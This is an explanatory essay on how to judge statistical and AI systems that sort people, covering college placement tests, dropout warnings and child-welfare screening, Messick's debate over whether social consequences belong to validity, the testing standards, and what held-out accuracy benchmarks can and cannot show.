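# Judging AI systems that sort and place people by their social consequences

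## What a valid test is, and what it means to sort people by score

Schools, employers and public agencies use scores to assign people to courses, jobs, services or categories. A sorting system is a statistical or AI system whose output helps make such decisions. Two fields have developed ways to judge these systems, using different evidence. Machine-learning researchers mostly check how well a model predicts outcomes in data it wasn't trained on. Educational testers check how far evidence supports a particular use of a score. Some of them, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, count the effects of that use on people as part of the evidence, though others dispute this view.

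At least 71 per cent of American colleges use a test to sort students into courses, according to *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024). For example, a community college, which is a public two-year college that takes nearly everyone who applies, scores new students on a mathematics test. Those who reach the cut-off start in a college-level course, and the rest start in a remedial one, which costs tuition but brings no credit toward a degree.

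To judge whether this was the right way to decide, the college needs to compare how students like her do when they start in the remedial course and when they start in the college-level course. A test score alone doesn't provide that comparison, however accurate it is. If she scores low, takes the remedial course and passes it, the college learns little from that, because she might have passed the college-level course straight away and saved a term. If low scorers fail college-level mathematics more often than high scorers do, the score does track something that matters in the course, but the remedial course may still not help low scorers.

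Colleges disagree on what to score. In Texas, according to MDRC's *Placement Matters* (2026), many entering students are placed solely by a statewide standardised test, and in autumn 2023 community colleges there judged more than 60 per cent of enrolling students unready for college-level work in mathematics, reading or writing. At SWIC, a community college in Illinois, students can enter a course by meeting any one of several measures, such as a C or higher in an earlier mathematics course, according to its *Multiple Measures Math Placement Guide* (2026). A student could therefore count as unready at one college and ready at another with the same knowledge of mathematics. The alternative to the ordinary course is also changing. By 2025 Texas and at least 28 other states had moved to corequisite teaching, in which students judged unready take the college-level course at once, with extra support.

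### What a score stands for

A score is the number or category that a test or model assigns to a person. The construct is the quality that the score is meant to reflect, here readiness for college mathematics. Nobody can observe readiness directly, so a college that wants to check its scores needs an outcome it can record, such as whether a student earned a C or better in her first college-level course. Testers call this outcome the criterion, and machine-learning researchers call it the label when a model learns to predict it. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, treat the creation of suitable labels as an important step in its own right. A label can fail to reflect the construct. For example, a student who was ready in September may fail in December because she took on a second job.

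Reliability is the consistency of a score. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) lists several ways to estimate it: giving the same people the test twice, giving them two equivalent forms, or checking whether they perform about equally well on similar items within one form. For essays, testers also compare the marks of different scorers. How much consistency to expect depends on the construct. A test of adding two-digit numbers should be very consistent, and an algebra test of the same length somewhat less so, because algebra is a broader subject.

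The standard error of measurement is the more useful figure for a decision about one person, because it expresses unreliability as a margin around the score. The usual formula multiplies the standard deviation of the scores (their typical spread around the average) by the square root of one minus the reliability. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error is 10 × √0.09, or 3 points, and a 95 per cent margin is about 6 points either way. A student two points below the cut-off and a student two points above it may therefore be equally good at mathematics but go to different courses.

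A reliable score can still be useless. Shoe size can be measured very reliably, but it doesn't help a mathematics department place students. A score must also be valid for its intended use. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last issued in 2014 by the American Educational Research Association and other professional bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. By this definition, it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test", because the same test can have several uses. A college might use a mathematics test to place a student in a course, and a school might use the same test to endorse her diploma. Placement assumes that she will benefit from a particular kind of teaching, while the diploma assumes that she has mastered a set curriculum. Evidence for one of these claims may not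 support the other.

This matters in practice because people use scores for new purposes. Camara, Liu and Mattern (2025), in *Assessment for Admission, Placement, and Outcomes in Higher Education*, note that the organisations behind the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admissions tests, list course placement among the purposes of their scores. Policymakers and others have also used admissions scores to screen job applicants, rank institutions and judge teachers, which the developers neither intended nor approved. The National Research Council's rule is that each new purpose needs its own validation. Under the 2014 standards, the developer must supply evidence for the uses it intends, and whoever adopts the test, such as a college, must evaluate that evidence for their own setting.

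Scores can misrepresent a construct in two main ways. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. A readiness test that contains only computation has this fault if the course also requires students to set up word problems and read graphs. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. A student who is still learning English may solve equations well but score badly on a mathematics test written in long, difficult English sentences. Fixing one fault can cause the other, since adding word problems to the computation test covers more of the construct but also requires more reading.

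### Prediction, selection and placement

A prediction is an estimate of something not yet known, for instance that a student has a 60 per cent chance of passing. The student is entitled to expect only that the estimate is good. But as Hardt and Recht observe, people almost always build predictors in order to act on them, and what she is entitled to expect then depends on the action.

Selection means choosing some people and turning others away. Robert Thorndike, a psychologist who studied testing, gave the example of a medical school with 1,000 applicants and 100 places. The school wants the 100 who will do best. It owes every applicant a fair comparison by the same standard, but it does not claim that rejection is good for the other 900.

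Placement means assigning everyone to one of several options, each meant to suit the people sent there. Camara and colleagues describe placement tests as informing decisions about courses for students the college has already admitted. When the college puts a student in a remedial course, it is in effect promising that she will do better by starting there, which is a much stronger promise than the medical school makes.

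Thorndike (1950), in *The Problem of Classification of Personnel*, worked out why the evidence must differ as well. His "classification" is pure placement, in which an army has as many jobs as recruits and must use everyone. His example has three people, three jobs and aptitude scores assumed to be perfectly valid.

| Aptitude for | Person I | Person II | Person III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 55 | 50 | 45 |
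| Job B | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Job C | 65 | 55 | 45 |

Of the six possible assignments, the one with the highest total, 165, gives job C to person I, job A to person II and job B to person III. Person I is the strongest or equal strongest candidate for every job, so ranking people by general ability does not solve the problem. The best assignment depends on how each person's aptitudes differ from job to job and how they compare with everyone else's. Person II is best at job C but does not get it. Thorndike aimed for the highest total, which can conflict with what suits a given individual when places are limited. A college with room in both of its mathematics courses does not face this conflict.

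With only two jobs, the useful quantity is the predicted difference between a person's success in one and in the other. Suppose that the predictions for both jobs are equally good, each correlating R with actual success. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no such relation.) Let p be the correlation between the two predictions, and t the correlation between people's actual success in one job and in the other. Thorndike's formula for how well the predicted difference matches the real one then reduces to

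R × √((1 − p) / (1 − t)).

If R is 0.5, t is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the result is about 0.22, less than half of R. If p is 1, meaning that both predictions put the same people ahead by the same margins, the result is zero however large R is. A test that predicts success in both jobs very well can therefore be useless for deciding which of the two jobs a person should do.

The 2014 standards give a school example of the same problem. A district tests children for kindergarten readiness and keeps out those with low scores. If high scorers perform better on kindergarten tasks, the test predicts readiness. But the district needs other evidence to claim that screening gives children the greatest benefit, because the low scorers might gain the most from attending. The college that sends low scorers to a remedial course is also making a claim about what benefits students.

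One way to examine such a claim is to predict outcomes separately for each route. Perkhounkova, Noble and Sawyer (2005), in *Modeling the Effectiveness of Developmental Instruction*, investigated a method that uses placement scores to predict college outcomes separately for students who take a remedial course first. If low scorers have better prospects by that route than by the direct one, that is some evidence for the placement rule. But two students with the same score may take different routes for reasons that the score does not capture and that also affect their results, such as confidence or a parent's advice.

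### Errors, probabilities and effects

The vocabulary for judging predictions is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a model predicts that 550 of 1,000 students would pass college-level mathematics and 450 would fail. The college then lets all 1,000 take the course, whatever their scores, and 600 pass. Of the 550 students predicted to pass, 480 do, and of the 450 predicted to fail, 330 fail.

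Accuracy is the share of predictions that came true, here 810 out of 1,000, or 81 per cent. Held-out accuracy is the same share in data that the model did not learn from. A false positive is a person for whom the model predicted an outcome that did not happen. If the outcome is passing, there are 70 false positives among the 400 who failed, a false positive rate of 17.5 per cent. A false negative is a person who had the outcome although the model predicted otherwise. There are 120 of these, or 20 per cent of the 600 who passed. Education Commission of the States' *Modernizing College Course Placement by Using Multiple Measures* calls the corresponding placement mistakes overplacement, when a student lands in a course too hard for her, and underplacement, when she lands in one she did not need. Which outcome counts as "positive" is a convention. In a dropout warning it is dropping out, so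 a false positive is a pupil whom the system flags and who would have graduated anyway.

A model that predicts probabilities is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, among students given a 70 per cent chance of passing, about 70 per cent should pass. Calibration alone does not make a model helpful. If about 600 of 1,000 students pass, a model that gave every student a 60 per cent chance would be calibrated but would not distinguish between them.

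None of these measures involves the alternative course. To compare the two courses, the college needs a treatment effect, which is the difference between a student's outcome in one course and in the other. No one can observe this difference for a single student, because she takes only one course. Researchers therefore estimate averages over groups, and the difficulty is finding groups that are alike in everything except the course they took.

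In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which option. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average, even in qualities that nobody recorded, so a difference in their later results is the effect of the option, apart from chance variation. A trial that randomly assigns students to a remedial or a college-level course measures the effect of the course, whereas one that randomly assigns them to two rival placement rules measures the effect of replacing one rule with the other. Many students would be placed in the same course under either rule.

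When a trial is impossible, researchers can sometimes use a cut-off score instead. Students just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same score but take different courses, so a jump in later results at that point is evidence of the courses' effect. This is called a regression discontinuity design. It works only if people cannot manipulate their scores to land on the side they want and nothing else changes at the cut-off. It estimates the effect for students near the cut-off, and a student who scored 30 points below it may respond quite differently.

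To compare effects across studies that use different tests, researchers divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation of the outcome. If remedial students average 20 points more than the comparison group on an exam whose standard deviation is 100, the effect size is 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that effect would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

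### Sorting systems in use

Some colleges have tried more elaborate course placement systems than the Texas cut-off or the Illinois list of measures. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes one at seven community colleges of the State University of New York. The system combined several measures of each entering student to choose between remedial and college-level courses in mathematics and English. Researchers then tested it in a randomised trial.

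Dropout warnings estimate which pupils are unlikely to finish school. In Nevada, a machine-learning algorithm from the software company Infinite Campus gives each pupil a "GRAD score" based on about 70 data points, including attendance and academic performance. The score runs from 50 to 150 and can change daily. A lower score means a higher risk of not graduating. WestEd (2025), a research organisation, reports that Nevada was the first state to build an indicator of this kind into its school funding formula. The Nevada Independent reports that pupils who score 72 or below, about the lowest fifth, qualify for extra funding. Education Week (2024) put this supplement at 35 cents for every dollar of the state's base funding per pupil, and found that schools in several states also use the score to pick out individual pupils for special attention.

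These two uses need separate validation. Random errors partly cancel out when a state combines the scores of all the pupils in a district, but not for the one pupil whom a counsellor passes over because her score was too high.

Applicant screening is selection in Thorndike's sense. HireVue, an American company, sells employers software that scores candidates' recorded interview answers, and the employer decides who advances. Public agencies use scores for triage, deciding which cases get their staff's limited time. France's family-benefits agency, the CNAF, scores recipient households for the risk of overpayment and directs its reviews toward those with high scores. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in 2016. Staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the estimated chance that the child will be in care outside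 the home within two years and helps them decide whether to send an investigator. Triage resembles selection in that the agency picks only some cases, but a family may experience being picked as a burden, and the agency may pass over a child who needed help.

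## The dispute over whether social consequences belong to validity

When a college uses a test score to place a student in a remedial course she does not need, she loses time and money. Testing specialists have disagreed for more than forty years about whether this kind of harm counts against the validity of the score. Nearly all of them want somebody to investigate it, but they disagree about whether doing so is part of validation, a separate duty of those who make and use tests, or a matter for policymakers.

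### Messick's unified concept

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, a large American test developer, objected to an older view that divided validity into three types. Content validity meant that experts judged the questions to cover the right material. Criterion validity meant that scores correlated with an outcome such as course grades, and construct validity meant that scores behaved as a theory of the quality being measured predicts. Developers could treat the three as substitutes, so a mathematics test could pass on its content alone, even if nobody had checked how its high scorers did in the course.

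In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) first separated the scientific question of whether a test adequately measures a characteristic from the ethical question of whether to use it for a given purpose. Testers answer the first with evidence about the scores, while the second requires them to appraise the likely social consequences. He then argued that values and evidence bear on both questions, because interpreting a score involves value judgements and a sound decision to use a test depends on knowing what it measures.

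Crossing the two distinctions gives a table of four cells. Messick developed the table further in his 1989 chapter on validity for the third edition of *Educational Measurement*, the field's main reference work, and restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a lecture he published in 1995.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Justification by evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, relevance to the purpose, and utility in the setting |
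| Justification by consequences | Construct validity and value implications | Construct validity, relevance, utility, value implications and social consequences |

A college might read a score as "not ready for college mathematics". The top left cell concerns whether the score reflects readiness. For the top right cell, the college also needs evidence that this kind of readiness matters in its own course and that the test is worth its costs. The bottom left cell covers the judgement in the words "not ready", which locate the problem in the student, although a different way of teaching the course might suit her. The bottom right cell covers what happens to students once the college acts on the score. Messick admitted that the cells overlap, since social consequences are a form of evidence and anyone who interprets a score is already using it. He put construct validity in all four cells because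 he thought every other judgement depends on what the score means.

He also divided the evidence into six aspects. For the mathematics test, the content aspect concerns whether the questions cover what the course requires. The substantive aspect concerns whether students answer them by doing mathematics, which a researcher might check by asking some of them to think aloud. The structural aspect concerns how the score combines the answers. Messick took his example from Michael Kane, a validity theorist who had listed the assumptions behind a test that assigns students to remedial algebra or calculus. Kane did not mention that a total score lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. Messick suggested that a profile of separate skills might place students better. The generalizability aspect concerns whether the score would mean the same with other questions, on other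 occasions and for other groups of students. The external aspect concerns how the score relates to other measures and to outcomes such as grades.

The last is the consequential aspect, which covers the value implications of the score as a basis for action and the actual and potential effects of using it. People often call this consequential validity, but Messick warned against treating it as a separate type. He thought the effects of using a score help establish what it means. A theory of readiness predicts that students who score low because their algebra is weak will improve with good algebra teaching. If they gain nothing from a good algebra course, perhaps weak algebra was not holding them back, and the college should reconsider how it interprets the score.

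### When a harmful effect counts against validity

Messick's rule about harm is narrower than his reputation suggests. Adverse social consequences count against the validity of a test's use only when they come from a flaw in the measurement, such as construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. Under the rule in his 1989 chapter, the validity of the use stands if investigators cannot trace the harm to such a flaw, or can show that a flaw is an unlikely cause.

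Suppose 200 students who are still learning English take the mathematics placement test, and 120 of them score below the cut-off. The college then gives them an equivalent test that puts the same mathematics in short, plain sentences, and only 70 score below it. About 50 students were placed in the remedial course because of the wording. If the college-level course requires little reading, the term they lose counts against the validity of the placement. The other 70 may lose a term too, and students learning English may still be placed in remedial courses more often than their classmates. But if this is because their schools taught them less mathematics, the test has correctly measured a real difference. Messick classed the consequences of validly measured differences as problems of social policy.

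A looser, popular reading is that a test is invalid if its results are harmful or unequal. All 120 cases would then count against the test, whatever their cause. So would any remaining gap between groups, and a developer could make the test "more valid" by adjusting scores until the gap closed. Messick explicitly rejected this reading. Whether a score's consequences are good or bad does not determine whether it is valid. Some employers had added points for minority applicants, or ranked people only within their own group, to get a social result they wanted. Messick noted that such adjustments change what the score means, and he counted them as construct-irrelevant variance.

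Tracing a harm to a flaw in the test is harder than it looks in the example, because someone must first decide what the construct includes. Messick noted that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", the broader goal that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had adopted. If the college defines readiness broadly, the 50 students who stumbled over the long sentences were less ready, and their lost term no longer traces to a flaw in the test. A developer can therefore keep a harm from counting against validity by choosing how to define the construct. Messick answered that evidence and argument must support the definition, but that requirement helps only if someone other than the developer can dispute the definition.

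The tracing rule also seems to miss the central risk in placement. If a test measures readiness perfectly but the remedial course it sends unready students to sets them back, the harm cannot be traced to any flaw in the score. Messick's table still covers this case, because using a score requires evidence of utility, by which he meant the benefits of testing relative to its costs. A college that cannot show a benefit from remedial placement lacks that evidence. The tracing rule therefore applies mainly to side effects, while the intended benefit of placement is part of the case for using the score.

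For both kinds of effect, Messick recommended weighing a proposed use of a test against its alternatives. An employer that wants higher productivity could train its workers rather than select better ones. A college could compare its remedial course with corequisite teaching, which might change its view of the test even if the scores stayed the same.

### Objections and replies

Two of the best-known defenders of including consequences in validity gave different reasons. Lee Cronbach, who had introduced construct validity with Paul Meehl in 1955, wrote in *Five Perspectives on the Validity Argument* (1988) that people who validate tests are obliged to review whether a testing practice has appropriate consequences for individuals and institutions, and above all to guard against adverse ones. He allowed that some readers might prefer to leave consequences out of the meaning of "validation",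 but said the obligation would remain.

Lorrie Shepard, an educational researcher, thought that Messick had not gone far enough. In *Evaluating Test Validity* (1993) she objected that his table let researchers start in the first cell, gather construct evidence for years and never reach the last. She proposed starting from how a test is used. Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022), by the testing specialist Scott Marion, quotes her three questions with approval: what the testing practice claims to do, what the arguments are for and against its aims, and what else it does in the system, for good or bad. One of her cases was special education, where a school that uses tests to place a child in a special class implies that the class will help. If it doesn't, on Shepard's account the claim behind the test's use is false, even if the test correctly identified a struggling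 child.

James Popham answered in *Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept* (1997) that validity is the accuracy of the inferences people draw from scores. A test might show correctly that a pupil cannot add fractions, and her school might respond by making her repeat the whole year. That decision may be foolish, but the inference about her skills is still accurate. Popham wanted test developers and users to examine such effects, but he feared that treating them as part of validity would confuse teachers and officials who had only just learned what the word meant. William Mehrens, writing in the same journal issue, also proposed limiting validity to the accuracy of inferences about a characteristic, leaving out whether the actions that follow are effective. A medical diagnosis, for example, can be correct even if the disease has no cure.

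Messick had already replied to the complaint that consequences burden the concept of validity. He held that values had always been part of validity, through the choice and naming of constructs, and that his framework only exposed them to debate. This is a good answer to someone who thinks interpretation is free of values, but it does not answer Popham, because the inference about fractions remains accurate whatever values lie behind it. Shepard's approach gives a better reply. Schools seldom give a test only to learn that a pupil cannot add fractions. They also infer that she should repeat the year or join another class, and part of that inference is that the change will benefit her. Popham's argument is therefore weakest for placement and strongest for side effects that no one claimed or denied.

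Robert Linn, who had edited the volume containing Messick's 1989 chapter, also gave a practical reason for keeping consequences within validity. He argued in 1997 that testers were more likely to study consequences if they regarded them as central to validation. The record since Messick's chapter gives this prediction little support. In *Sources of Validity Evidence for Educational and Psychological Tests* (2008), Gregory Cizek, Sharyn Rosenberg and Heather Koons examined published reviews of 283 tests and found evidence on consequences for only a handful. Testers might have studied consequences even less without Messick, but including them in the definition of validity hadn't made studying them routine.

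Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden made a more radical objection in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). By their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer is valid for temperature because a change in temperature moves the mercury. It would be valid even if nobody had gathered evidence of this, or if a factory owner used its readings to justify dangerous working conditions. On this account, validity is a fact about the test, and Messick confused it with a judgement about the evidence, which he then expanded to include the effects of use.

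The definition has the advantage of requiring a mechanism. A college that adopted it would have to explain how mathematical ability produces right answers, and a correlation with grades would not be enough. But the definition fits many sorting scores badly. "Readiness for college mathematics" may not be a single attribute that could cause anything, since it is partly a relation between what a student knows and what a particular course demands. The definition is also easy to satisfy. A mathematics test in difficult English would meet it as long as mathematical ability also affected the scores. And a college with a valid test in this sense would still have to decide whether to place students by it. Borsboom and his colleagues accept this. They regard validity as only one of the qualities that matter in a test, and use other names for the rest.

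Messick wanted a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both interpretations and actions. In *Defining and Distinguishing Validity* (2012), Cizek argued that evidence about what a score means cannot be added to evidence about the consequences of using it. Strong evidence that a score reflects mathematical ability does not make up for a harmful use, nor does a beneficial use strengthen that evidence. He proposed separate inquiries, with separate conclusions, into what the score means and whether its use is justified. He placed consequences in the second inquiry, together with costs, fairness and alternatives. Messick's 1979 report started from much the same two questions, though he went on to join them.

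Marion, who appeared with Cizek at a 2022 discussion of validity and has long disagreed with him, replied that most tests exist to support some action, so an account of a score's meaning that leaves out the action omits the reason for testing. Yet Marion conceded a good deal to Cizek when the organisers asked which part of modern theory most hinders validation, and Marion named the lack of guidance on how to combine the evidence into an overall judgement. Marion's example of a practical remedy was a "validity scorecard" from the test developer Cognia, which summarises how far the evidence supports each intended interpretation and use. Such a scorecard need not produce one verdict, and an evaluator who follows Cizek could fill it in without changing anything.

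### What the professional standards require

The American Educational Research Association (AERA) issues the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* with two partners. One is the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), and the other is the American Psychological Association (APA). Under the 2014 edition, what a tester has to show about an effect depends on its origin. Standard 1.5 covers promised effects. A developer who states or implies that using a score in a certain way will produce a specific outcome should give grounds and evidence for expecting it. Standard 1.6 extends this to claims of indirect benefits, such as the claim that a new examination will improve teaching.

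Standard 1.25, which covers unintended effects, is very close to Messick's tracing rule. Under the standard, testers should try to find out whether such effects arise because the test is sensitive to characteristics it was not meant to assess or because it fails to represent the construct fully. The accompanying discussion gives the example of an employer whose test leads it to hire two groups at different rates. The difference in hiring does not by itself reduce validity if the groups differ in a skill the job requires, but it does if the test demands advanced reading for a job that needs very little. Effects with neither cause may still influence the decision to use the test, but they do not make the interpretation less valid.

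The standards thus take a middle position. A college that buys a placement test on the promise that low scorers will benefit from remedial teaching can ask the developer for evidence of that benefit. If the remedial course also separates students from their friends, and some students leave college as a result, the 2014 edition requires an attempt to find the cause. If the cause lies outside the test, the edition leaves it to others to weigh that consequence.

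Suzanne Lane and Marion wrote the validity chapter in the fifth edition of *Educational Measurement*, published in December 2025. Marion had announced its position three years earlier, when he wrote that it was time to end the debate and recognise that consequences are central to evaluating validity. He argued that essentially all the tests his colleagues deal with support uses that could do harm, so evaluators should fully integrate evidence about good and bad effects. His example was "through-year" tests, which American schools give several times a year and combine into an annual result. Researchers could study whether that result is comparable to one from a single spring test, but nearly all the programmes also claim that the results improve teaching, and Marion had not seen evidence or arguments to support many of their claims. He also worried that using one system both to guide teaching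 and to hold schools to account would have harmful effects. Under the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a developer who promises better teaching must already provide evidence for it. Marion would also have evaluators study, as part of validation, effects that nobody promised and nobody can trace to the test.

The three bodies are now revising the standards. In April 2026 AERA and NCME invited their members to comment at three joint sessions. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists one on the foundations, the part of the book that includes the chapter on validity. Another covered proposed changes to the chapters on applications, including workplace testing and the use of tests to hold schools to account. In June, according to NCME's *President's Message* (2026), the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn. On 18 October the comment portal of APA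 (2026) had no call for comments on the standards. None of these notices contains proposed wording on consequences or on AI. In September NCME's *Testing Standards* page still showed the 2014 edition.

Zahner, Steedle and colleagues (2025) report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that members who responded wanted the new edition to address machine learning and automation, and to attend to fairness throughout. The 2014 revision had touched on one of the problems. As NCME describes it, developers want to keep their algorithms proprietary, but test users need to evaluate what those algorithms do, for instance when software marks essays. NCME's *President's Message* (2026) for August announced a task force on responsible AI, whose plans include explaining measurement principles to AI and data science professionals. This work is mainly about AI inside educational assessments,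 and a testing organisation may never review a model that picks out families for investigation or pupils for extra help.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

One way to find out is to imagine the community college asking evaluators who hold different positions to each evaluate its placement rule. Students learning English fall below the cut-off unusually often, and nobody knows whether the remedial course helps.

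| | Consequences inside validity | Separate but compulsory inquiry | Matter for policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the score reflect readiness? | Gathers evidence | Gathers evidence | Gathers evidence |
| Why do English learners score lower? | Looks for flaws in the test | Looks for flaws in the test | Looks for flaws in the test |
| Does remedial placement help? | Studies it as part of validation | Studies it before approving the use | Leaves it to the college's leaders to commission a study |
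| Conclusion if the score is accurate but placement does harm | The score is not valid for placement | The score is valid, but its use is unjustified | The score is valid, and the leaders must decide what to do |

All three evaluators investigate the wording of the test, because difficult sentences make the inference about mathematics inaccurate, and even Popham would count that against validity. The evaluator who counts consequences as part of validity and the one who treats them as a separate duty also do the same study of the remedial course. Their conclusions differ, but both would tell the college to stop. To this extent, Messick's followers disagree with Popham and Cizek only about what the word "validity" should mean.

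It matters more to students whether anyone has to study the effects before the college acts. An evaluator who leaves this to policymakers can hand in a complete and favourable report without knowing whether the course helps. The college's leaders may then order a study, or they may see the word "valid" and assume that somebody has already done one. One reason to leave effects to policymakers is that a testing specialist has no special authority to decide how much delay for some students is worth how much support for others. Elected or appointed officials at least answer to someone for that decision, but they need to know the effects in order to make it. Measuring what a remedial course does to its students is empirical work, so evaluators can do it and still leave the value judgement to officials.

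The definition of validity still has some practical effect. If a college's contract requires a "valid" placement test, the definition determines what the seller must show and what the college must find out for itself. Marion complains that developers and users already hold each other responsible for validation. A definition that includes consequences could worsen this, since the developer does not control the remedial course and the college did not write the test. A definition that excludes them lets the developer stop before studying them, and the college may never study them either. Neither definition settles who pays for the study, so the college would have to specify that in the contract either way.

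Separate conclusions are more useful when one score has several uses. If the college learns only that its test is "not valid for placement", it cannot tell whether to replace the test or the remedial course. If it learns that the scores are accurate but the course does harm, it can tell that the problem is the course. An evaluator who keeps consequences inside validity can also report this by giving the reasons for the verdict, and Messick in effect requires those reasons because he insists on asking how the consequences came about. Borsboom's objection is less about wording than the others, because he and his colleagues disagree with Messick about whether validity is a property of a test or a judgement about its interpretation. They would still disagree about this even if they agreed on who must study the remedial course.

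### Scores that predict an outcome and name no construct

These arguments were first made about tests, whose developers normally name the quality they mean to measure. Many sorting systems have only a label, the outcome they are trained to predict. Allegheny County's screening tool predicts a child's removal from home, and one could read its score as a claim about only that event.

Messick noted that difficult reading passages are a flaw in a test of subject knowledge. But if the test is meant only to predict performance on a criterion that also requires reading, differences in reading skill are relevant and the score is valid for that purpose. By the same reasoning, any input that helps a model predict its label is relevant by definition, so no harm could be traced to construct-irrelevant variance and the tracing rule would never apply. An evaluator would then need to check little beyond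 held-out accuracy.

In practice, people who use a score that predicts an event usually interpret it as measuring a construct. Messick defined scores broadly enough to include any summary of regularities in behaviour, so his theory applies to a model's output as soon as someone interprets it. Staff who take calls about possible neglect are trying to judge whether a child is in danger. If the model predicts removal from home and they read a high score as a sign of danger, they are inferring more than it predicts. Removal also depends on how closely caseworkers watch a family and on what a court decides, so a model could predict removal very well and danger much less well. If a family scores high only because caseworkers watched it more closely than others, the burden of a resulting investigation traces to construct-irrelevant variance, even though the model's developers never named a construct.

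The flaw in this case is in the label, and testers have long had a similar worry about criteria. Messick wrote that a score's correlation with a criterion should make sense given what the criterion is presumed to embody, and he warned that criteria can be contaminated. An evaluator can examine removal from home for underrepresentation and irrelevant variance, as she would a test. Some machine-learning researchers already use the vocabulary of validity this way. But an unwanted influence is likely to be harder to trace in a model than in a test. A tester can rewrite one long sentence and see whether scores change. Nevada's estimate of which pupils will graduate is built from some 70 data points. In a score like that, several inputs may carry the same unwanted influence, and an outsider may have no access to the model.

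Some of these arguments apply to AI systems more easily than others. By Borsboom's definition, a model that predicts removal without measuring any attribute is not a valid measurement of anything, however accurate it is, so the decision to use it needs some other justification. Cizek's distinction needs only a small change, so that one inquiry examines whether the predictions are accurate and the other whether acting on them is justified. Shepard's questions need no change, because they begin with what people claim the practice does.

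Popham's argument is harder to apply to forecasts. He could say that a pupil's inability to add fractions is a fact at the time of the test, whatever her school does afterwards, but the response to a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose that a dropout warning flags 100 pupils, of whom 80 would leave school without help. The school helps all of them, and 30 of the 80 stay. The share of warnings that came true falls from 80 to 50 per cent because the help worked. The developer can reply that the forecast was about what would happen without extra help, but then the records of a school that acts on the warnings cannot show by themselves whether the forecast was right.

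## What accuracy benchmarks show and what they leave out

Developers usually test a dropout model on past pupils, because they already know which of them graduated. In this held-out method, they build the model on some of the records, use it to predict the outcomes in the rest, and count its mistakes. A benchmark makes this kind of test public, so that many teams can try their models on the same data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a prediction target, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric that scores the predictions, and a ranking of the models by score.

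The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 applied this method to people's lives. Its data came from a study that had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. Teams received thousands of recorded features and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the teenager's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The organisers scored 160 submissions against unreleased answers from the latest round of interviews.

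### From the test error to the expected error

The score of a model f on the evaluation set is its empirical error:

L̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here n is the number of pupils in the evaluation set, xᵢ is what the records contain about pupil i, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction and yᵢ is the label. The function ℓ gives the size of each mistake, and Σ adds them up over all n pupils. If ℓ is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the empirical error is the share of wrong predictions. A model with an error of 0.14 then has a held-out accuracy of 86 per cent.

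A school cares more about pupils who are not in the evaluation set. The quantity that matters for them is the expected error:

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

X and Y are the records and the outcome of a pupil drawn at random from the whole population, and E is the average over all draws. Nobody can calculate this average directly, because nobody has the whole population's outcomes. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the empirical error a good estimate of this average, though weaker versions of them are sometimes enough.

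The evaluation data must be independent of the model. A developer breaks this condition by training on the evaluation set, and a research field can gradually weaken it by tuning models to the same test for years. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked for such over-tuning on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition. They gathered new photographs by the original procedure, and well-known models did 11 to 14 per cent worse on them, although the ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer models, whereas over-tuning should have made it at least as large as for older ones. Recht and his colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences between the old and new photographs.

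The evaluation set must also consist of independent draws from the population in which the school will use the model. Data that record outcomes only for people whom earlier decisions let through do not meet this condition, and even a very large dataset may not. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use to decide whom to hold before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. But in some places that use it, people violently reoffend at less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

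Finally, the evaluation set must be large enough to give a precise score. If a model is correct for 86 per cent of 1,000 pupils, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. With 100 pupils, it is about 7 points. Rankings of models can be less stable than their scores. When researchers repeatedly redrew the evaluation data of the Fragile Families Challenge, the winning model for school grades changed in more than half of the draws.

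### From a score to a decision

If all three conditions hold, the developer knows how often the model will be wrong about similar pupils. People usually want to conclude more, and Freiesleben and Zezulka use Michael Kane's work to set out what each further conclusion requires. To extend a result to other datasets, a researcher needs evidence that the scores will be similar there. To extend it to a general task, such as predicting how young people's lives will go, she needs reasons to think that the target, data and metric represent that task. To treat the best score as the best anyone could achieve, she must also show that more data, better questions or other models would not improve it.

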